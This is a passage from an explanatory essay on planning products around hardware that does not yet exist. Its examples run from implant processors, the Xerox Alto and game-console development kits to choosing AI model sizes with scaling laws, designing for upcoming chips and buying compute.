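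Incerti and colleagues found that the upgrades were good value mainly because they prevented total failure, which leaves the user unable to hear through the implant. So far, clinics had usually been able to replace broken processors with donated ones. If that supply ran out, the right time to upgrade would depend on how long old processors could be kept working. For people with one implant, the processor age at which an upgrade would cost A$50,000 per extra year of healthy life was about 11 years if processors became irreparable at 20 years, but only 4 years if they became irreparable at 15.

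Nobody knows which figure is right. The oldest processor in the study was 19 years old and still working, and the manufacturer had not released reliability data for the older models. A health service planning these upgrades has to forecast when spare parts will run out, with less evidence than Kurzweil had for forecasting the price of cameras.

### The Argus II

The Argus II, a retinal implant from the American company Second Sight, was built on the same plan as a cochlear implant. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a processor on the user's belt, which controlled a grid of 60 electrodes on the retina. Users with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensitive cells, could see simple shapes in black and white, and one could again make out the stripes of a pedestrian crossing.

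The device won approval in the European Union in 2011 and in the United States in 2013. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (2026) reports that Second Sight, after years of financial trouble, began phasing it out in 2019 and paused all technical support in 2020. More than 350 people had received the device, according to Fierce Biotech. The company had decided to focus on Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain directly.

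A fault in the replaceable part could now end a user's artificial vision. Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* reports that Jeroen Perk's belt processor broke in November 2020 and the company could not help. Perk had to search online forums for someone with spare parts. Another user, Ross Doerr, could not have an MRI scan because of the implant, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software*. Doerr told Science Friday that the company had offered "lifetime support", which turned out to mean support for as long as the company lasted.

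Second Sight merged with a maker of drug-delivery implants in 2022 to form Vivani Medical. The vision work passed to a subsidiary, Cortigent, which Vivani planned in 2025 to spin off, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. Cortigent said it looked forward to advancing Orion in 2026 and eventually starting a larger trial. Little seems to have improved for people with an Argus II. The American device database, AccessGUDID, lists the belt processor under Cortigent's name as "Not in Commercial Distribution" in its entry *Argus II Video Processing Unit (VPU)*. Some people whose devices still worked took part in research published in October 2025.

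Another company's retinal implant, PRIMA, went on sale in the European Union in July 2026. Funk (2026) reports in *Eye Implant To Restore Sight Goes on Market in European Union* that it too pairs a chip in the eye with special glasses. PRIMA treats age-related macular degeneration, so it is not a replacement for the Argus II, and its users will depend on its manufacturer in much the same way.

### Deciding in advance who bears the loss

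The design rule for all these products is to put the uncertain part where someone can change it later. Kurzweil's team did this by keeping the reading machine's software separate from any particular camera, and implant makers do it by keeping the processor outside the body. The connection between the two parts then has to last as long as the part that stays. For example, even the most advanced processor is useless to a patient if it cannot drive electrodes that a surgeon implanted twenty years earlier.

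The Argus II's design followed this rule, but the device still failed its users because only one company could supply the part that wore out. To reduce that risk, a maker can plan before the first operation to build spare processors while the production line is still running. About 350 spares would have been enough to give every Argus II user one. The maker can also set aside money for repairs, or arrange for another manufacturer to receive the designs if it stops supporting the device. But spares deteriorate in storage, and a second manufacturer would need regulatory approval and a reason to serve so few people.

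These precautions cost money, and a company working on a rare disease may have none to spare. Second Sight received American approval for the Argus II through a special route for devices that help small groups of patients. If the law had required the company to guarantee decades of support, it might never have sold the device, and its users would have had no artificial vision. But Margaret McLean, an ethicist quoted by Upworthy Science, argues that implant makers owe their customers more support than other companies do, because nobody can trade in an implant like a car. If a maker cannot afford that support, it should at least tell patients before the operation how many years of repairs it has paid for and what will happen to them after that.

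## Developing on stand-ins for unfinished machines: the Alto and game consoles

Kurzweil's team could write much of its recognition software without owning the camera that the software would eventually use. Other programs are harder to design without the hardware, because developers can't tell whether they work well until people try them on a screen. For these, developers can use a stand-in, an existing machine used in place of the unfinished one. The stand-in often costs many times as much as the finished machine will, because the same performance is more expensive today.

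In 1973, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen the size of a sheet of paper. They wanted to find out what people would do with such a computer once it became cheap, rather than to sell it.

### Kay's date for the notebook computer

The idea came partly from Alan Kay, who joined PARC soon after it opened in 1970. In *The Early History Of Smalltalk*, Kay recalls reading Gordon Moore's forecast in 1965 while helping to debug a room-sized computer. It made little impression on him at the time, but two years later, while designing a desktop machine called FLEX, he realised that if Moore was right, the room-sized computers would one day fit on a desk too.

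In the summer of 1968 Kay saw an early flat-panel display, a one-inch square of glass and neon gas, at the University of Illinois. He spent the rest of the conference calculating when the electronics of the FLEX machine would fit on the back of a screen like that. Using Moore's law, he estimated the late 1970s or early 1980s, which seemed too far off to worry about. Later that year he watched children writing programs and decided that a computer should be as portable as a book. He made a cardboard model of one, which he called the Dynabook, and by pouring in lead pellets found that it would have to weigh less than two pounds.

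Kay also gave a later date in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Machine That Changed The World; Interview with Alan Kay* (1990), where he remembered concluding in 1968 that a notebook computer was 20 years away. The two dates may differ because Moore revised his law. FLEX had about 700 chips, and fitting all their circuits onto one chip would take about nine and a half doublings. That would happen in about 1978 at Moore's original rate, or about 1987 at the slower rate he adopted in 1975. This is a rough reconstruction, and Kay may just have remembered the date differently.

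By 1992 Kay was writing on a five-pound notebook computer, which sold for under $700 by the end of the year. He thought it was better than the Dynabook in some measurable ways and worse in others. The later date was fairly accurate for the electronics, although the computer weighed more than twice as much as his model. Kay said in the interview that the chip makers' projections had been wrong by only a few per cent in more than 20 years. That is generous, since Moore had halved his own projected rate during that time.

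### Paying for a later machine early

Nobody could build a Dynabook in 1972, so Kay wanted what he called "interim Dynabooks", desk-sized computers on which his group could write software and test it with children. An executive at Xerox refused him the money in May. That September two colleagues, Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker, offered to build the machines with about $230,000 that Kay had set aside for other equipment.

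In *Why Alto*, a memo to PARC's Computer Science Laboratory, Lampson (1972) proposed making 10 to 30 Altos at about $10,500 each. Memory and the disk each accounted for about a third of the cost. Lampson argued that the machine's "computational overkill" would let programmers concentrate on what their software could do instead of making it run fast. He added that if the researchers were wrong about the value of cheap personal computers, they could use the Alto to find out why.

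Kay's $230,000 paid for 15 machines at about $15,300 each, nearly 50% more than Lampson's estimate. According to the Computer History Museum's *Alto I CPU with monitor, mouse, keyboard and 5-key chording keyset*, Thacker said the first machine cost $12,000. Xerox might have had to charge $40,000 to cover its other costs and make a profit.

Lampson (1988), in *Personal Distributed Computing*, compares that price with the price of a personal computer in 1984, when about $3,500 bought a machine with four times the Alto's memory and disk space but a display half the size. Ignoring inflation, a dollar therefore bought about 46 times as much memory as in 1974, a doubling roughly every 1.8 years.

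The researchers at PARC aimed to start on a new kind of system five to ten years before anyone could sell it. They expected the hardware to become affordable before they had worked out what software to run on it. Thacker began building the Alto in November 1972, and two prototypes were running by April 1973. A group at Xerox in Los Angeles delivered the first thirty production machines between May and September 1974. By October 1976 an Alto user had a text editor, three drawing programs, high-quality printing, shared file storage and electronic mail.

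Thacker could build the prototypes quickly partly because he reused memory boards from an earlier PARC computer. He also kept the design flexible, so that programmers could add new instructions to the processor, but he made a serious mistake in not making it easier to add memory. In *Personal Distributed Computing*, Thacker says the team would have done so if it had understood how quickly chips would improve and how long people would keep using the Alto.

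The original Alto had 128 kilobytes of memory, and a full-screen image took up almost half of it. At a reunion reported in the Computer History Museum's *From Alto to AI* (2023), the Alto's developers remembered text disappearing from the bottom of the screen when a program needed the memory. Xerox later raised the memory to 512 kilobytes, but programs had difficulty using the extra, and a version of the programming language Lisp failed on the Alto mainly for lack of memory. The Alto's designers had bet on chips improving rapidly, but they still underestimated the pace.

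Lampson had made the opposite mistake about price. In his 1972 editorial, which Thacker quotes, he predicted that within five years a computer as powerful as a large IBM mainframe would cost perhaps $500 to manufacture. The 1984 computer would have cost about $1,000 to make if its ratio of price to cost was the same as the Alto's. The comparison is loose, because that computer also had a display and a disk, but the forecast seems to have been several years too early.

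### From the Alto to a product

The Alto was a great success inside Xerox. *Alto* (1979), a paper on its design, reports that nearly a thousand were in regular use by that summer, and Kay says that Xerox eventually built about 2,000. The Star, an office computer released in 1981, was Xerox's commercial product based on the Alto. Its programmers also had to work without the machine they were writing for, because Xerox was still designing it.

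*A retrospective on the development of Star* (Harslem and Nelson, 1982) describes how Xerox wrote the Star's software before its hardware was ready. Each programmer had an Alto from the beginning. But the Star depended on virtual memory, which uses the disk to run programs too large for main memory. The Alto lacked it, so Xerox added a more powerful research computer, the Dolphin, which could imitate the new workstation at reduced speed. All three machines ran programs in the same language, Mesa, so the programmers could move their work from one to the next and were partly independent of when the new hardware would arrive.

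During 1980, three or four programmers shared each Dolphin and had to sign up for time to run and debug their work. Harslem and Nelson call this year significantly more frustrating and less productive than the others. The shortage affected a large team, which spent 93 person-years on the Star over three and a half years. Extra Dolphins would have been expensive, but so was paying skilled programmers for months of waiting.

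The stand-ins did not prevent other delays. The team built three successive designs for mixing text, graphics and page layout, and better hardware would not have helped the designers find out which page layout people would prefer. The team wrote more than 400,000 lines of code to produce a first release of 255,000, and had to adapt to a major change in the file system only three months before that release.

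The Star cost $16,595 and sold only about 25,000 units, according to the Westport Tech Museum's *Today in Computer History*. Even 10,000 sales would be surprising, according to a contemporary article in Stanford University's *Xerox Star and Macintosh*. The article criticized the prices of a basic system, $9,995, and the laser printer it was meant to work with, $38,000. The Star ran about three times as fast as an Alto and typically had four times as much memory as the original model. Xerox had used much of the improvement in hardware to make the machine more powerful, but a cheaper one might have sold better.

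The Star also lacked a spreadsheet at first, although spreadsheets were persuading many businesses to buy small computers. Lampson admits that the Alto's developers had overlooked the idea. They made a point of using the systems they built, which helped them find faults quickly, but a research laboratory had little use for a spreadsheet except at budget time. The developers could learn from using the Alto how a future computer would behave, but to learn what else people wanted from one, they would have had to lend it to people in other jobs, such as accountants.

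### How studios write games for an unreleased console

A console maker wants games on sale the day its console launches, so studios have to start writing them at least a year earlier. They usually begin with a target specification, which describes the expected processor, graphics chip, memory and controller. Programmers can test some of their code on an existing computer with similar parts or on a simulator, a program that imitates the unfinished chips.

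The maker then sends out early development kits, which may contain prototype chips or run more slowly than the finished console. Final kits have the same chips as the machine that customers will buy, often with extra memory and tools for finding faults. A studio needs a final kit to measure how fast its game will run on the finished console. It spends much of the remaining time optimising the game by rewriting code and simplifying scenes until it runs fast enough. A game that shows 30 images a second has 33 milliseconds to produce each one, so a scene that takes 40 milliseconds on the final kit is too slow, even if it ran fast enough on the stand-in.

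The stand-in for the Nintendo 64, released in 1996, was a workstation from Silicon Graphics (SGI), which designed the console's main chips. The British studio Rare used one to develop *GoldenEye 007*, a shooter based on the James Bond film. Engadget's *James Bond meets Virtua Cop* (2012) describes the machine, an Onyx, as a $150,000 computer the size of a small refrigerator and the closest available match for the new console's performance. Eric Johnston, who worked on a *Star Wars* game planned for the console's launch, recalls in *Inside the Nintendo 64* that the Onyx he used cost $250,000 and needed its own power outlet. He and a colleague had a desk at SGI, where they tested the console's hardware as it progressed.

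Even with such an expensive workstation, Rare had to guess a lot. Shacknews' *Rocket Jump* reports that the team had no official development kit at first and tested the game with modified controllers from a rival console, the Sega Saturn. The finished Nintendo 64 drew polygons, the flat shapes that make up a three-dimensional scene, faster than the Onyx did, but the game's textures, the images that cover those shapes, slowed it down, and the team had to change its plans.

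Average speed is therefore a poor way to choose a stand-in. Suppose a machine draws polygons and applies textures at the same time, so the slower task determines how long each image takes. On the workstation, a scene might need 30 milliseconds for polygons and 20 for textures, which gives 33 images a second. If the console needs 20 milliseconds for polygons and 45 for textures, it produces only 22 images a second, even though it draws polygons 1.5 times as fast. The studio would have to cut the texture work by about a quarter to reach 30 images a second. AI developers run a similar risk when they use small trial runs to plan a large training run, because a problem may appear only at the larger size.

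Rare also underestimated how fast the console would be. Martin Hollis, GoldenEye's director, told MCV that he had thought a multiplayer game would need a lot of computing power. MCV's *How did GoldenEye's multiplayer grow from a single paragraph* reports that the original design therefore connected two consoles so two people could play against each other. The finished game let four people play on one console, and this became one of its most popular features. The mistake did little harm because the team still had time to change the design.

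The stand-in and the early chips were useful to the console's designers too. SGI invited Hollis to write test programs for some of the first chips off the production line. In an account quoted in Nintendo Life's *GoldenEye 007 Director Martin Hollis Found a Weakness in the N64* (2016), he said the chips drew fewer triangles per second than expected. The head of the project asked to see the code, hoping it was inefficient, but the fault was in the connection to the memory. SGI very nearly had the chips made again. Hollis had heard that this could cost a million dollars, and thought the delay might cost far more.

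The console was already late; Nintendo had hoped to release it by Christmas 1995 (NE_Brian, 2016). Nintendo said it needed more time for software, while a former SGI engineer blamed the chips. Giles Goddard, a programmer then working for Nintendo, remembers a wish to get things right rather than any single large problem. The delay gave studios more time to finish their games, but Rare took even longer. In *The Making of GoldenEye 007*, Hollis (2004) calls it embarrassing that the film was two years old by June 1997, when the game was about to come out.

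Before releasing the Xbox 360 in 2005, Microsoft gave studios a much cheaper stand-in, Apple's Power Mac G5. It chose the Macs because their processors belonged to the same family as the one it was designing for the console, so programmers could get their code working on the right kind of processor early. But the Macs had two processors, while the console had three cores, which are processors that share a single chip. Studios couldn't be sure how well a game divided its work among three cores until better kits arrived.

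### Programs written for faster processors

Developers of ordinary computer software had no manufacturer to tell them what hardware their customers would own in four years, but for about three decades they hardly needed to know. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, reports that single-processor speed rose 40% to 50% a year, and every existing program ran faster on a new computer without any change.

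Software companies came to rely on processors getting faster. Larus, then a researcher at Microsoft, describes a cycle in which faster processors let companies add features, and larger programs needed larger teams. Those teams adopted programming languages that saved them effort but made programs slower, so customers wanted faster processors again. A program Larus wrote just to display a greeting used about five times as much memory in C#, a newer language, as in C. The processor speed and memory that Microsoft recommended for Windows grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip.

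Single-processor speed began to rise much more slowly from about 2004. Faster chips produced more heat than computers could remove, and designers were running out of ways to carry out several of a program's instructions at once. Manufacturers could still double the number of transistors every two years, and they used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip.

A program gains from this only if its work can be divided among the cores. Let p be the share of the work that can be divided, n the number of cores, and s the speed of each core compared with the old processor. The program then runs faster by a factor of

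s / ((1 − p) + p/n)

From 1996 to 2004, computers got 41% faster each year, according to figures that Larus cites. A team that started a program in 2003 and planned to release it in 2007 could therefore expect customers to have processors four times as fast. If customers instead bought chips with four cores, each running at 80% of the old speed, the program's speed would depend on how it was written.

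| Share of the work that can be divided | Speed compared with the 2003 processor |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 times |
| Half | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times |
| All | 3.2 times |

The speeds in this example are invented, and many early multicore chips had only two cores, but designers did face this problem. A program that could not divide its work would have run more slowly than on the old processor, and even one that divided half of its work would have reached only a third of the planned speed. Some designers could rewrite their programs for several cores, but this is difficult late in a project because different parts of a program may need the same data at the same moment.

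Moore's law had remained accurate throughout, but the team had wrongly assumed that more transistors would keep making a single processor faster, as they had for thirty years. Software developers could protect themselves by designing for the computers their customers already had and treating any extra speed as a bonus. But while processors were still improving quickly, a rival that planned for faster machines could offer more features.

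### What a published specification gives a studio

A console studio does not have to make that choice. Once it has the console's final specification, it knows the machine's speed and memory, and every buyer of that model has the same machine. By contrast, even if a software company in 1996 had known that processors would improve by 40% to 50% a year, its estimate for four years later would have ranged from 3.8 to 5.1 times the 1996 speed, and not all of its customers would have bought new computers.

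A console's specification also stays the same for years, so what programmers learn about an awkward design stays useful. Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, used a processor called the Cell, which combined one general-purpose core with several smaller ones. Games could use six of the smaller cores, each with only 256 kilobytes of its own memory. Programmers had to divide a game into small pieces and move the data in and out themselves, which made early games difficult to write. But a studio that had solved these problems could reuse its methods in its next game. PC software developers could not count on customers having the same processor three years later.

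Console makers sometimes change a specification late. Microsoft doubled the Xbox 360's planned memory to 512 megabytes after pressure from Epic Games, the studio that made *Gears of War*. Sony announced in February 2013 that the PlayStation 4 would have 8 gigabytes, when many developers had been planning for 4. Studios can adapt to more memory fairly easily, because a game that fits into the smaller amount still runs and its artists can use more detailed images. A cut would be much worse, since a studio might have to remove finished parts of its game. A preliminary specification is therefore most useful to a studio when the maker treats it as a minimum.

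The maker bears the risk that that minimum will cost more than expected. Suppose it promises studios a certain amount of memory, expecting to pay $40 per console at launch, and the price rises to $120. If the maker keeps its retail price the same, it loses an extra $80 on each console, or $800 million on ten million of them. It could charge customers more or postpone the launch, but fitting less memory would break games that studios had written for the original amount.

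Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as AI data centres bought more of the supply, so a maker planning its next console could no longer assume that the same amount of memory would be cheaper by launch. A published specification protects a studio from having to redesign its game when prices rise, but it cannot guarantee that the console will arrive on time or that enough people will be able to afford it.

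## Planning training runs and AI products around later chips and models

The developer of a large AI model has to choose the model's size to suit a cluster of chips that may still be under construction, unlike a game studio that has a console's final specification. Changing the size later usually means restarting the training run. Developers reduce the risk of choosing the wrong size by training much smaller models first and extrapolating from them.

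### Choosing a model size for the expected cluster

A company reserves power and chips first, because a large data centre takes about two years to build. It then estimates how much computation the cluster will supply. Suppose it expects 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and plans to train for 120 days. At full speed the chips would perform about 10^27 operations, but they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or each other. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that developers using Nvidia's H800 chip get 15% to 35% of its peak speed in the main part of training. At 30%, the company would get 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

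Next, engineers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and find the scaling law that best fits the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did this with 240 training runs that they reconstructed from a graph in an earlier paper. They obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

As before, L is the error, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of data, here counted in tokens (words or parts of words). With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less data. The best plan is the combination of N and D that gives the lowest error.

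| Plan | Weights | Tokens | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run with a thousandth of the compute | 53 billion | 1.0 trillion | 1.993 |
| Best plan for the expected compute | 1.8 trillion | 28.5 trillion | 1.868 |
| Half the compute, model size unchanged | 1.8 trillion | 14.3 trillion | 1.876 |
| Half the compute, best size for it | 1.3 trillion | 20.3 trillion | 1.875 |

The error can never fall below 1.817 under this formula. A thousand times more compute cuts the amount above that minimum from 0.176 to 0.051.

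The last two rows show what happens if the chips run at only 15% of their peak speed. The company loses half its compute, and choosing the wrong model size adds a loss equivalent to about another 4%. The larger effect comes later, because the model has about 40% more weights than it should and is about 40% more expensive to run.

A badly fitted formula can do more damage. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, showed that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of data they were trained on. With the compute used to train Gopher, the best model would have been four times smaller and trained on four times as much data. The researchers trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher. But Besiroglu and colleagues checked the paper's formula and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The formula implied training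 on about 70 tokens per weight, while Chinchilla used 20, which the paper's two other methods supported.

For the cluster in the example, the faulty formula would recommend 0.7 trillion weights and 73 trillion tokens. If the corrected formula is right and the company could find that much text, this plan would waste about a quarter of the compute. The corrected formula is also far from certain at this scale, because the runs behind it used at most about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. Developers fit their own constants and have to refit them when their methods change.

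The plan with the lowest error is also rarely the cheapest overall. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per weight minimises error for a fixed training budget, without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data so that it is cheaper to run. In the example, a model with 0.99 trillion weights could match the 1.8-trillion model if it learned from 62 trillion tokens, which takes 18% more training compute. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so after some 35 trillion tokens the smaller model would have saved as much compute as its extra training used. Customers using a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in five weeks. The company therefore needs to forecast its customers' demand as well as its chips.

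### Trial runs and the GPT-4 prediction

Before the full run, engineers do trial runs of increasing size because some faults appear only in large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes one that arose while the company was developing its V4 models. Training often became unstable when engineers stacked many layers with hyper-connections, a recent technique that widens the path carrying information from one layer of a network to the next.

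A small trial can miss this because the growth compounds with each layer. If each layer makes the signal 5% stronger, five layers strengthen it by 28%, but 60 layers make it 19 times as strong. DeepSeek's engineers put a mathematical constraint on the connections so that the connections could not amplify the signal. This added 6.7% to the time of the affected training stage.

OpenAI used small models to predict the error of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If a developer always chooses the best size and amount of data for its compute, C, the scaling law reduces to

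L = aC^b + c

Here c is the error that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, b is about −0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the error above c. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting this curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The engineers predicted GPT-4's final error shortly after the run began, without looking at any partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate.

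OpenAI measured the error on its own program code, a sensible choice because none of that code was in the training data, so memorising the training text would not have helped the model. However, OpenAI made this prediction after committing to the run. It published neither the model's size nor its compute, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult the prediction was. The company could also forecast the error much more reliably than some of the abilities that customers would pay for.

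### GPT-4.5: an accurate forecast and a disappointing product

OpenAI began planning GPT-4.5 about two years before its release in February 2025, when it knew that a big new cluster was coming. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on a conversation with three of the people who built the model, the aim was to make it ten times smarter than GPT-4. In practice this meant about ten times the compute. By OpenAI's convention, a whole version number stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a number meant a tenfold one.

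The team started preparing about a year before the training run. It did several very large trial runs and checked whether improvements that had worked in small models still helped as the models grew. For the last six to nine months, the researchers designing the model worked closely with the engineers building the computer systems, so that the design would suit the machines. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers had to divide the run among several clusters, which the software for GPT-4 could not have handled.

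OpenAI started the run with many problems unsolved because fixing them all first would have delayed it unreasonably. New chips fail more often in their first months, and the engineers pointed out that a plan based on normal failure rates will underestimate early failures. Training was so slow at first that the status tracker showed about two years to completion. The estimate shrank as the team fixed faults during the run.

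One fault crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps, which made it easy to ignore. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the real one got the fewest votes. It was a mistake in a simple addition function in PyTorch, the open-source software they were using. Fixing it also resolved several other faults that had seemed unrelated. According to Deciphr AI, the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

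GPT-4.5 performed about as well as OpenAI had predicted. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen said the model was the expected next point on the trend and that returns from additional compute were not tailing off. Users found the improvement harder to see. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought everything was a little better but in ways that were hard to point to.

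By then OpenAI could also improve its models by training them to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. These reasoning models use more computation on each question. OpenAI had released its first one, o1, in September 2024, well over a year after planning for GPT-4.5 began. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares GPT-4.5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o, and with a small reasoning model, o3-mini.

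| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME '24) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 knew far more than o3-mini and did better on the freelance jobs, but did much worse in mathematics. Developers paid $150 per million output tokens, ten times the price of the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT. Kahn reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) that its capabilities already lagged behind competitors' models. OpenAI stopped offering it to developers in July 2025, less than five months after the launch. In August it released GPT-5, which combined the two approaches and, according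 to OpenAI, scored 74.9% on the test of fixing software faults.

OpenAI had correctly forecast what ten times more compute would do to one kind of model, but that forecast could not show that another method would soon provide some of the same abilities much more cheaply. Chen argued in defence that the two methods complement each other, because a model needs knowledge before it can reason with it. That seems right, and GPT-4.5's wide knowledge may well have been useful in building later models. But as a product to sell in 2025, GPT-4.5 was a poor use of a very large cluster.

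OpenAI could recover from the disappointment because it had not put all its compute into one run. Denain and Wu estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went to experiments and basic research. The share spent on final runs was about 23% for the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, also Chinese. A developer that had spent nearly its whole compute budget on the final run would have had no reasoning models to fall back on when they became important.

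### Designing a model for coming chips

Model size is only one of the choices that depend on the hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek fitted its V3 model to 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as Nvidia's better-known H100 but exchange data more slowly. V3 consists of many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, so it activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. Training it took about a tenth as much computation per token as training Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token.

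With this design, each token has to travel to the chips that hold the right experts, so the network between the chips limits the model's speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, at 50 gigabytes a second, these transfers take about 242 microseconds for each of the model's 61 layers. That comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second. On a newer Nvidia system that moves 900 gigabytes a second, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens a second. Both limits are theoretical, but they show how much faster a model designed for slow connections could run once faster ones arrive.

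In August 2025 DeepSeek chose a number format for its V3.1 model that was meant for Chinese chips due out soon (Fortune, 2025). The company did not name the chips' manufacturer, according to Jiang's *DeepSeek's 'UE8M0 FP8' innovation seen as boost for China's AI self-sufficiency*. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* describes how the company's one-sentence comment sent Chinese chip shares up sharply.

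Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and FP8 uses only eight bits per number. These numbers cover a narrow range, so each group shares a scale factor. In DeepSeek's version, UE8M0, every scale factor must be a power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8.

Suppose the largest number in a group is 900 and the format can store values up to 448. An exact scale factor would be about 2.01, but UE8M0 allows only powers of two, so it has to use 4. The largest stored value is then 225, which leaves about half the range unused and makes very small numbers more likely to round to zero. In return, the chip can be simpler, because multiplying by a power of two only requires adding to the number's exponent.

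This bet carried little risk. Chips that accept any scale factor also accept powers of two, so DeepSeek could keep using its existing hardware. If the new chips had arrived a year late, the company would have lost a little precision and not much else.

DeepSeek made a similar bet with its V4 models, which it previewed in April 2026. They store most of their weights as four-bit numbers, which saves memory immediately. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers, but that future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently. DeepSeek also developed a method of hiding the delay in moving data between chips. It tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and the models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use.

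But DeepSeek had too few chips to offer its larger model cheaply. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash, a difference the company blamed on a shortage of high-end computing capacity. DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei could supply enough of its new Ascend 950 systems. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, put that in the second half of 2026.

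DeepSeek's next plan depends much more on Huawei. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek intends to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training V5. Huawei says its chips did part of V4-Flash's training. But in June 2026 Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chip makers were doing well at running models but still struggling with training them. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a small numerical fault can spoil the result.

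The software is at least further along. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. It also notes that DeepSeek cannot buy all the compute it needs. The company might therefore have no good substitute if the Ascend 950 proved unsuitable for training V5, whereas it could have run V3.1 on the chips it already had.

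### Designing a chip for models that do not exist yet

Chip designers have to guess which models people will run years later. Google has made its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015, and in 2021 its engineers published ten lessons from the first three generations. One was that Google's models needed about 1.5 times as much memory and computation each year. At that rate, if a chip takes two years to design and is used for three, the models at the end of its life will need about 7.6 times as much as when design began (1.5^5). The engineers advised leaving spare capacity.

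Spare capacity does not help if the kind of model changes. BERT, an early language model based on the transformer, appeared in 2018. Two years later, models of that type made up 28% of the work on Google's TPUs, including on chips whose designers could not have known about them. The first TPU also handled only whole numbers, but some applications turned out to need fractions, so Google added support for them in later chips.

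AI developers can reduce the guesswork by telling chip makers what they need. *DeepSeek-V4* includes a list of requests, one of them with a formula. For each byte that V4-Pro sends between chips, it performs 6,144 operations. Data can therefore arrive during the calculations without slowing them down as long as

(operations per second) / (bytes per second) ≤ 6,144

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek suggests that manufacturers stop increasing the connection's speed at about that point and use the remaining space on the chip for something else.

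Following this advice exactly would be risky for a manufacturer. The figure of 6,144 is twice the internal width of V4-Pro's experts, so a later model with experts half as wide would need twice the bandwidth. DeepSeek could change its design within months, while the manufacturer would have to sell the same chip for years. Asking several developers and building for the most demanding of them would be safer, although the extra bandwidth would raise the price for everyone else.

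### Buying too little compute or too much

A company also has to decide how much compute to buy for customers it does not have yet. In spring 2026, several developers had too little compute. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited customers' use of their models because demand was surging. Some Chinese developers also raised prices and stopped selling unlimited subscriptions.

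A company that is short of chips can rent more at short notice, but at a high price. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and few planners would have ordered enough chips in advance for that much growth.

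The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic will pay this amount over many years and expects to keep growing, but it will still owe the money if demand grows more slowly than forecast.

The rule that set the date for the misuse filter also applies here. Let p be the long-term price of a chip for an hour and s the short-term price. Reserving a chip that turns out to be unnecessary wastes p, and failing to reserve one that the company needs costs an extra s − p. The cheapest plan on average is to keep reserving chips until the probability of needing one more falls to

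p / s

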